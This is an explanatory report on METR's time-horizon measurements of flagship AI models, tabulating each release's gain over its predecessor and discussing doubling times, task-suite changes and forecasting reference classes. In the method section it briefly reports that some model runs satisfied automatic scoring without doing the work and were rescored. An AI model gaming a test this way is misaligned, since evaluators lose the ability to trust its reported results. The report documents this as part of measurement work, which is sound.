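# How much each new flagship AI model gains on independent tests of autonomy: the record and its use in forecasting

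## What counts as a release, a score and a step

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies release a new flagship model every few months. Outside organisations test some of these models for autonomy, meaning how long or how hard a task a model can finish on its own. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR publishes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

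Forecasters use these scores to estimate how far a named upcoming model will score above its predecessor, which has already been tested. They can look up how much earlier models gained over their own predecessors, but the size of those gains depends partly on which model counts as the predecessor. The same three Anthropic models, for example, can show either one very large gain or two smaller ones.

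### Evaluators and releases

An evaluation is third-party when an organisation other than the developer picks the tasks, runs the model and decides what to publish. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it gets its money mainly from philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no cash, from AI companies. It also works with these companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it went on sale, which required OpenAI to grant access.

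The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests, including tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, republishes METR's scores on its *METR Time Horizons* page, so a horizon quoted from Epoch is not a second measurement. Epoch also produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The index uses the statistical framework from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to put many standard tests on one scale.

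This report counts only flagships, meaning the model each developer presents as its most capable general release at the time. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic's flagship was Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's was Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the two were competing for first place on one independent ranking. The same article covered two models that were not flagships. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, so it was not a general release, and Meta's cheap Muse Ember was meant for repetitive work under the direction of a bigger model. METR dates a release to the day the developer first publicly announced the model.

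### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which METR's own staff developed. They first timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of 170 tasks, which ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick the shell script out of four file names, and one eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom graphics-chip code. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without a human time, researchers estimated one.

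METR then runs the model on the same tasks inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. The model attempted each task about eight times in the original study, and six times according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run either passes or fails. Where a task yields a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the work, and rescore them.

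Next METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. The first, *h*, is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The second, *β*, is the steepness of the fall. The fitting procedure picks the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most likely, and it gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. Setting the probability to *p* and solving for *t* gives the formula that METR uses to read off a horizon at any success rate:

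p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At *p* = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, and the 50% horizon is simply *h*. At *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4.

METR put the 50% horizon, *h*, of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. METR's other figures for the model imply a *β* of about 0.6, so 1/*β* is 1.67 and the 80% horizon is 719 × 0.25^1.67, or about 71 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. With a steeper curve, where *β* is 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of about three hours. Because the slope is shallow, the predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 70% on a three-hour task to 40% on a 24-hour one.

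The gap between the two horizons varies across models. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model can therefore gain a lot on one horizon and little on the other, so forecasters have to specify which one they are predicting.

### METR's task suites

It also has to name the task suite, the fixed set of tasks behind the score. METR has used three:

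- **TH1** (March 2025) is the original set of 170 tasks.
- **TH1.1** (January 2026) has 228. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, dropped 15, revised 53 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved its runs to Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute.
- **TH2** (November 2026) followed because the best models were running out of tasks to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated. The new measurements came out with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

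Changing the test suite changes a model's score even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 on TH1.1, while the company's earlier o3 went from 94 to 121. GPT-5's gain over o3 is therefore 1.5x on the old suite and 1.8x on the new one. Mistakenly comparing GPT-5's new score with o3's old one gives 2.3x, and half of that apparent gain comes from the change of suite.

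### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can run unattended. According to METR, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

A model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon, although one sentence on Epoch AI's page describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. For example, o3 has a horizon of under two hours but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so 50% does not mean an even chance of success on each task.

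The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. The tasks in TH1 and TH1.1 come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people whose times set the scale start each task without prior context, like a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues gave issues from METR's own code to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to about 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who already knows the project.

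Measurements on real work also suggest that agents do worse there than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimated that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. The curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts about 70% at three hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is loose because OpenAI made its own estimates and the models differ, but METR's caveats would lead one to expect a gap in that direction. Success also varied with the kind of work, as OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of those in writing code to serve models. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

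Forecasters can still predict the score, but a correct prediction that a model will reach 20 hours on METR's suite does not mean that the model can take over half of all 20-hour jobs.

### Steps and doublings

A step is a new model's time horizon divided by that of the model it is compared with. A move from one hour to two is a 2x step, and so is a move from ten hours to twenty.

Ratios suit this measure because the scale is logarithmic. An extra hour would be a huge change to a five-minute horizon but would be within the measurement error for a 12-hour one. Ratios would also be unaffected if METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, because both horizons in a step would be too long by that factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found something similar in a reanalysis of METR's data. A systematic error in the human times could move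 individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time (the time in which the best horizon doubles on a fitted trend) changed by less than 10% in every variant.

Averaging ratios directly gives misleading results. Suppose a developer's horizon rises by 4x with one release and falls to a quarter with the next, which leaves it where it began. The plain average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.1x, as if each release had roughly doubled the score. Counting in doublings, the base-2 logarithm of the step, avoids this problem. A 4x step is two doublings, a 0.25x step is minus two, and the average is zero. METR has used this unit from the start, and its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave the pace of progress as one to four doublings per year.

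However, the same ratio can be harder to gain at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the scores of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small improvement in a model can multiply its time horizon, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the gain from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to OpenAI's o1, at about 40, falls in that range. Forecasters should probably give the big steps from those years less weight when estimating what today's models will gain.

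### Choosing the predecessor

There are two standard ways to choose the model for comparison. A same-developer step starts from the score of the company's previous flagship and is below 1 if the new model scores worse. A record step starts from the best earlier score by any developer. It counts only when the new model sets a record, so it is always above 1.

GPT-5 scored 137 minutes at launch, compared with 92 for o3 and 110 for the previous record holder, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Its same-developer step was therefore 1.5x, but its record step was only 1.2x. Opus 4.6 had a much larger record step, scoring about twice as high as the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, after only two months (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

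Record steps suit questions about how high the top score will be, and same-developer steps suit questions about a named model. Using record steps for a named model assumes that it will set a record, because the data exclude every release that did not.

Even with the method settled, the size of a step depends on which model counts as the previous flagship. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. METR measured them at 86, 114 and 289 minutes on TH1. Counting all three gives two steps, 1.3x and 2.5x, which average 0.87 doublings, or about 1.8x per release. If a forecaster leaves out Opus 4.1 as a minor refresh, there is a single step of 3.4x. Total progress is 1.75 doublings either way, but the average Anthropic step is nearly twice as large when Opus 4.1 is left out.

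Opus 4.5's gain could also be measured from a model other than Opus 4.1. One candidate is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic's cheaper mid-sized line, which was released in September and outscored Opus 4.1. Another is the OpenAI model that had the highest earlier score on TH1.

| Opus 4.5 (289 minutes) compared with | Earlier score on TH1 | Step | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 3.4x | 1.75 |
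| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 minutes | 2.5x | 1.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 2.4x | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (record step) | 173 minutes | 1.7x | 0.74 |

METR did not rescore Opus 4.1 on TH1.1, which removes part of the choice about which models to count. The only step between Opus models in that table is from Opus 4, at 101 minutes, to Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, or 3.2 times as long. A missing score merges two steps into one larger step, just as deciding to skip a model does.

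These choices affect both the reference class, which is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable with the one to be predicted, and the base rate, which is how often something happened in that set, or by how much. If the question is whether the next Anthropic flagship will at least double its predecessor's horizon, and the reference class is the Opus models on TH1, the base rate is one in two with Opus 4.1 on the list and one in one without it. One or two cases are weak evidence. Widening the class to every developer's flagships adds cases but mixes small refreshes such as Opus 4.1 with new generations such as GPT-5.

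## METR's published scores, one flagship at a time

METR scored 33 models on TH1 but only 14 of them again on TH1.1, so the older suite has the longer run of flagships. METR said it left out some models because they were no longer publicly available, the oldest because they needed large changes to their scaffold, and others because they had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. The table below shows both suites, and each step compares two scores from the same suite.

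All the scores predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table uses METR's first published figure for Claude Opus 4.6, 14 hours 30 minutes (870 minutes), because dividing the corrected 719 minutes by Opus 4.5's uncorrected 320 minutes would mix two versions of the fit.

| Flagship | Released | TH1, 50% horizon | Step on TH1 | TH1.1, 50% horizon | Step on TH1.1 |
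|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2.4 seconds | | | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 3.7x | | |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 seconds | 4.1x | | |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 8.9x | 3.5 minutes | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 1.6x | 3.6 minutes | 1.0x |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 1.1x | 5 minutes | 1.4x |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | about 40 minutes | 4.3x | about 40 minutes | 8x |
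| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 minutes | 2.4x | 121 minutes | 3.0x |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 minutes | 1.5x | 214 minutes | 1.8x |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 minutes | | 60 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 minutes | 1.5x | 101 minutes | 1.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 114 minutes | 1.3x | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 minutes | 2.5x | 320 minutes | 3.2x (from Opus 4) |
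| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | | | 870 minutes | 2.7x |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 39 minutes | | | |
| **xAI** | | | | | |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 109 minutes | | | |

Most of these scores come from METR's comparison of the two suites. The three oldest come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's TH1 data, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's comes from tdo. The o1 score is rounded.

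The Anthropic list starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is not in the table. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on TH1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 8.8 times as long, but that gain covers more than one release and would distort a count of single steps. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max briefly held the record, but it is missing because it was a specialised coding model and so does not meet the definition of a flagship.

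Google and xAI have one score each here, so they have no steps. METR's dated log of scored models has later entries for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the counts below exclude them. The counts cover OpenAI's releases up to GPT-5 and Anthropic's up to Opus 4.6.

### Gains over the same developer's last flagship

The TH1 column contains 11 same-developer steps, and Opus 4.6 adds a twelfth from TH1.1. Three of the 12 date from before GPT-4, when OpenAI released flagships a year or more apart and horizons were measured in seconds. Those three are among the four largest, so including them changes the distribution a lot.

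| Same-developer steps | All 12 | The 9 since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| Lower quartile | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| Median | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| Upper quartile | 3.9x | 2.6x |
| Largest | 8.9x | 4.3x |
| Average, in doublings | 1.30 (2.5x) | 0.94 (1.9x) |
| Above 2x | 7 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Below 1x | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

The nine later steps are the better guide to a current release. Their median is 1.6x, but a few large steps raise their average, taken in doublings, to 1.9x. Five of the nine fall between 1.1x and 1.6x and the other four between 2.4x and 4.3x, so none equals the average. Nine cases are too few to show that there are two kinds of release.

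Nine steps are also too few to settle how often a new flagship at least doubles its predecessor's score. Four of the nine did (44%), but if the nine were independent draws from one stable process, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 14% to 79%. No step was below 1x, but this is similarly weak evidence about how often scores fall. If a quarter of flagships scored worse than their predecessors, nine gains in a row would still occur about 8% of the time.

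The record would include a fall in score if updates to existing models counted as releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times without renaming it, and METR scored some of the updates separately. *AI Doubling Rate* gives scores of 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version, 5.4 for the January 2024 version and 6.6 for the April 2024 version, which makes the January update a 0.6x step. Counting the January and April updates as releases gives 11 steps since GPT-4, one of them below 1x, and lowers the average from 1.9x to 1.7x. For a question about a named new flagship, it makes more sense to leave the updates out, because a developer has more reason to hold back a flagship that does worse than the model it replaces than a routine update that makes the model cheaper or fixes some other complaint.

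OpenAI's five steps since GPT-4 average 0.94 doublings and Anthropic's four average 0.95, both about 1.9x. The median step is 1.6x for OpenAI and 2.0x for Anthropic. Nearly half of OpenAI's total gain came with a single release, o1, while Anthropic had two modest steps followed by two large ones. On these numbers, there is no good reason to give the two companies separate base rates. Anthropic's last two steps might be the start of a faster pace or just two large steps in a row.

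Google's position in mid-2025 shows how the record of the two leading developers could mislead about a third. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39 minutes, less than half of o3's 94, and tdo remarked that this was worse than expected for such a good model. A Google flagship that only matched GPT-5 would have scored 3.5 times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of a trailing developer's gain comes from catching up, and the two leaders' record includes very little of that.

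### Gains over the best earlier score

By METR's count, 17 of the 33 models on TH1 set a record when they came out. The first was GPT-2, so there were 16 steps from one record to the next. Each step starts where the last one ended, so their average size depends only on the first and last records. The time horizon rose from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 12.8 doublings, or 0.80 per step (1.7x). Counting from GPT-4, there were 13 steps and 5.7 doublings, or 0.44 per step (1.4x), compared with 1.9x for steps between models from the same developer over nearly the same period.

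| Record set by | Previous best | Record step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 1.6x |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1x |
| Four models, ending with o1 | GPT-4o | 4.3x in all, 1.4x each on average |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | 1.4x |
| o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7x |
| Grok 4 | o3 | 1.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Grok 4 | 1.05x |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.2x |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (not a flagship) | GPT-5 | 1.3x |
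| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (TH1.1) | GPT-5.2 | about 2x |

Nine of these rows show a single step by a flagship, with a median of 1.4x and quartiles of 1.1x and 1.7x. The smallest step is Opus 4.1's 1.05x, and the largest is Opus 4.6's, the only one to reach 2x. Before GPT-4, OpenAI held every record, so its steps over the previous record were also steps over its own previous model. Those three steps were 3.7x, 4.1x and 8.9x. Including them raises the median to 1.6x and puts three or four of the 12 steps above 2x, depending on the rounding of Opus 4.6's step.

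Record steps became smaller than same-developer steps once several companies were competing at the top. Between April and August 2025, the record went from OpenAI to xAI, then to Anthropic, and then back to OpenAI. OpenAI's own horizon grew 1.5x in that time, but the record table splits that growth into three steps. Opus 4.1's step is easy to miss because Anthropic released the model two days before GPT-5 and METR published both scores together, so people at the time compared GPT-5 with Grok 4.

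A forecaster who applies the 1.4x average to a named model is likely to predict too small a gain over the developer's own previous flagship. Applying 1.9x to the current record would usually predict too high a top score. If the next flagship comes from the company that already holds the record, both gains are measured from the same model, as they were for OpenAI up to 2023, but the 1.4x average still leaves out releases that fell short of the record.

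Of the 13 post-GPT-4 flagships with a score mentioned here, all but Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record, though sometimes for only a couple of days. This high share partly reflects which models METR chose to test.

### The same steps on the newer suite

The typical step is larger under TH1.1 than under TH1. The eight same-developer steps in the TH1.1 column average 1.22 doublings, or 2.3x, with a median of about 2.2x.

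Part of the increase comes from the missing score for Opus 4.1, which merges two Anthropic steps into one. If the total gain were spread over nine steps, as on TH1, the average would be 2.1x. The rest of the increase, from 1.9x to 2.1x, comes from changes METR made to the tasks and the testing software. These lowered the scores of early models and raised those of recent ones, which widened the gap between them. The original GPT-4's score fell by 35% and GPT-4 Turbo's by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

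The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 widened the gap between GPT-4o and o3 the most. On TH1, o3's horizon was ten times as long as GPT-4o's, and on TH1.1 it was 24 times as long. GPT-4 Turbo had a larger gain than GPT-4o on TH1 (1.6x against 1.1x) but a smaller one on TH1.1 (1.0x against 1.4x).

METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the new suite an improvement overall. Neither suite is the definitive measure of a step's size. A forecast should depend on which suite will be used to resolve the question, and a base rate from TH1 is probably too low for a question about TH1.1.

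### Where the big gains came from

GPT-4 made the largest step in the table, from 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes. The next largest came with o1, when OpenAI changed how it built its models. It trained o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Together, o1 and o3 raised OpenAI's horizon from 9 minutes to 94 on TH1 in less than a year. Neither of the two flagships before them, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, had doubled its predecessor's horizon.

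The earlier advice to give less weight to the big steps of those years needs some qualification. It rested on Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models. But the same analysis estimated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those estimates accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's published horizons.

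The match implies that METR's published number is a good measure of a model's ability even where it is a poor estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate is poor where difficulty doesn't rise at a constant rate with the logarithm of human time, as METR's fitting method assumes. So the jump from GPT-4o to o1 may have been a large gain in ability, even if "from 9 minutes to 40" is the wrong way to describe it. A forecaster who wants to predict METR's published score has less reason to discount the jump than one who wants to know what length of task a model can handle. A stronger reason for caution is that o1 introduced a new training method, and the next flagship may not.

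Opus 4.6's gain is the best documented of the large steps because METR examined which tasks produced it. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested whether the scores depended on them. Removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but it cut Opus 4.6's corrected horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

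Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. TH1.1 includes five of them, all public. Opus 4.5 had already succeeded every time on one of the five. On the other four, the success rates changed as follows:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
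| Working out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |

METR asked Anthropic whether training on the tasks could explain Opus 4.6's high scores, and Anthropic replied that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also noted that RE-Bench tasks reward repeated attempts to improve a measured result, and that Opus 4.6 did especially well on other tasks of that kind in Anthropic's own tests. It treated the high scores as apparently legitimate and as an example of how much a handful of tasks can matter.

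With all the tasks included, the corrected step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is between 2.2x and 2.8x, depending on how much of the maximum 20% correction applied to Opus 4.5. If removing the public tasks changed Opus 4.5's score by no more than 10%, as it did for most models, the step on private tasks alone would be between about 1.2x and 1.9x. Three post-GPT-4 steps would then be above 2x, instead of four. Opus 4.6 did improve on Opus 4.5, but whether it more than doubled Opus 4.5's time horizon depends on four research tasks.

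### Small steps and the 80% horizon

Some well-known releases were small steps. GPT-5 had a new generation number, but its step on TH1 was 1.5x, about the same as Opus 4's over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A forecaster who expected a new generation number to bring a jump like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have predicted a step about six times as large. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 both kept the generation number 4, but their steps were 1.3x and 2.5x.

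GPT-4o's 1.1x gain over GPT-4 Turbo is so small that it may not be real. When METR reran GPT-4o on the TH1 tasks with different testing software, its score fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, below GPT-4 Turbo's published 8.5.

The record contains fewer scores at 80% success than at 50%, and the 80% horizons do not always track the 50% horizons. tdo gives the 80% horizon on TH1 as 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for both o3 and Opus 4. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 1.25 times o3's at 80%, compared with 1.5 times at 50%. The previous best 80% horizon was also 20 minutes, so GPT-5 raised that record by the same factor of 1.25.

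A model can lead on the 50% horizon without leading on the 80% horizon. Grok 4 held the published 50% record before GPT-5, at 110 minutes, but its 80% horizon cannot have been longer than the 20 minutes of o3 and Opus 4. Grok 4 succeeded more often than o3 on long tasks but was no more reliable on short ones. The 50% distribution above is therefore only a rough guide to gains in the 80% horizon, and the one direct comparison between successive flagships suggests that it might overstate them.

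### The end of TH1.1

Large steps eventually took the leading models past the range that TH1.1 could measure. The middle half of the steps after GPT-4 were increases of 1.4x to 2.6x. A step of that size from Opus 4.6's corrected 12 hours would put its successor at 17 to 32 hours. METR considers TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so even a fairly ordinary step would have produced a score above METR's limit.

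The warning dates from 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. A score exactly at the 16-hour limit would be 1.3 times that of Opus 4.6. Above that limit, TH1.1 can show that a model did better than Opus 4.6 but gives little idea of how much better, so the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos would not belong in the same distribution as the other steps.

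METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When it compared earlier estimates with measured human times, 80% were within a factor of four. Adding longer tasks would give the suite some that the best models fail, but timing people on them would be more expensive.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR presented its new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development, and reported that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The new TH2 suite still bases its difficulty scale on human working time. One appendix covers estimating difficulty and timing people, and another covers checking the resulting horizons. The update also introduces a capability index, the MCI, with its own modelling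 method.

Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which on a time-horizon chart means that the horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals. This supports measuring gains in doublings, but it doesn't determine how large the next model's step will be. None of the steps counted above comes from TH2, and the change from TH1 to TH1.1 altered individual steps far more than it altered the overall growth trend. A forecaster with a question about TH2 needs to start from the predecessor's TH2 score and allow for a different distribution of steps from the one above.

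That caution also has a theoretical basis. A month before METR's update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty might not keep rising with human time at the same rate in tasks longer than those in TH1.1. If 40-hour tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI models than 20-hour ones, a small improvement in a model could double its horizon. If difficulty rises steeply instead, a large improvement might barely change the horizon. The chart would then show a sudden acceleration or a plateau even if the pace of progress had not changed. METR's original fitting method would not detect the problem, because it assumes a constant rate.

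The update also included tasks that require judgement, on which the models did much worse. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Training methods probably explain this. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A computer can check the time-horizon tasks in TH1 and TH1.1, so all the steps in the tables above measure progress on the kind of work that current training improves most. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not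 surprised by the models' results on open-ended tasks.

METR had seen signs of the same gap before. In its original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The judgement tasks in the November update extend this to deciding what is worth testing, which good research depends on. A flagship could double its predecessor's time horizon and still design evaluations that researchers would not use.

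## Whether the time between releases predicts the step

Flagships since GPT-4 have had time horizons 1.9 times as long as their predecessors' on average, but the gaps between releases ranged from 73 to 237 days. OpenAI's flagships of 2023 and 2024 came out about seven months apart, while Anthropic's Opus models have come out 73 to 111 days apart. If horizons grow at a steady rate, a model released sooner after its predecessor should gain less. An average from the years of slow releases would then overestimate the step for a company that now releases a flagship every two or three months.

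Forecasters can allow for this by converting the gap into an expected gain:

expected step = 2^(days since predecessor / doubling time)

The expected step, measured in doublings, is the number of days between releases divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 207 days, a model released 207 days after its predecessor should have twice the predecessor's horizon, and one released after 75 days should have 1.3 times the predecessor's horizon.

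The rule helps explain why same-developer steps have been larger than record steps. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, a new record came every 76 days and added 0.44 doublings, on average. Successive flagships from the same developer came 136 days apart and added 0.94 doublings, on average. That is one doubling every 172 days for records and every 144 days for same-developer steps, so most of the difference in step size comes from the longer time between releases.

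Individual steps follow the rule much less closely. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has had three gaps of more than six months between releases, followed by steps of 1.6x, 1.1x and 4.3x. Across the nine same-developer steps since GPT-4, the correlation between the gap in days and the gain in doublings is 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only nine cases, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so a strong relationship is still possible.

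Part of the reason is that progress sped up as the gaps got shorter. OpenAI's three long gaps averaged 211 days and brought an average gain of 0.96 doublings. The six later gaps, at OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 99 days and 0.93 doublings. The doubling time fell by about half along with the gap, so the typical step stayed about the same. Forecasters therefore need a doubling time that suits the current period.

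### The fitted doubling times

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, and its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. In January 2026, METR published new fits that included later models, with separate figures for each task suite and for shorter periods.

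| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Expected step after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 166–240 | 1.4x |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 | 1.4x |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 | 1.5x |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 1.6x |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | none given | 1.8x |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | none given | 2.0x |

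The doubling times are more certain than the individual scores behind them. If METR picks tasks that are unusually hard for AI models, every model scores lower, but the slope of the trend line barely changes. The interval around the 207-day doubling time is only about 19% either way.

The choice of suite still matters. Switching to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. None of these fits uses TH2, the suite in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

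The 89-day figure is the least secure. METR had only 11 record-setting models on TH1.1, and some came out before 2024. The starting date also leaves out most of a slow period. OpenAI's horizon on TH1.1 rose only from 3.5 to 5 minutes in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The best horizon then rose from GPT-4o's 5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 in 18 months, which is six doublings, or one every 93 days.

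All the fits assume exponential growth. METR says an exponential curve matched the scores up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever faster and reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown and small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. If growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and forecasts that assume a fixed doubling time will eventually be too low.

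The trend lines also run through models that set records, so they describe how fast the best score rises. A forecaster who applies them to a particular model has to assume that its developer is keeping pace with the leaders. Google was behind in mid-2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro came out about five and a half months after the version of 2.5 Pro that METR tested, and its corrected score on TH1.1 was about 3.7 hours, or 5.7 times as long. Even if the change of test suite inflated that gain by 55%, as much as it raised GPT-5's score, the step would still be about 3.7x, compared with the 1.7x expected from a 207-day doubling time.

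### Whether the faster rate will last

The doubling time to use for the next release depends on why progress sped up. Those who expect a slowdown point to reinforcement learning, the training method OpenAI used to build o1. When companies began using it on a large scale, it took a small share of their computing budgets, so they could increase spending on it tenfold without greatly increasing the total. Once it takes a large share, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

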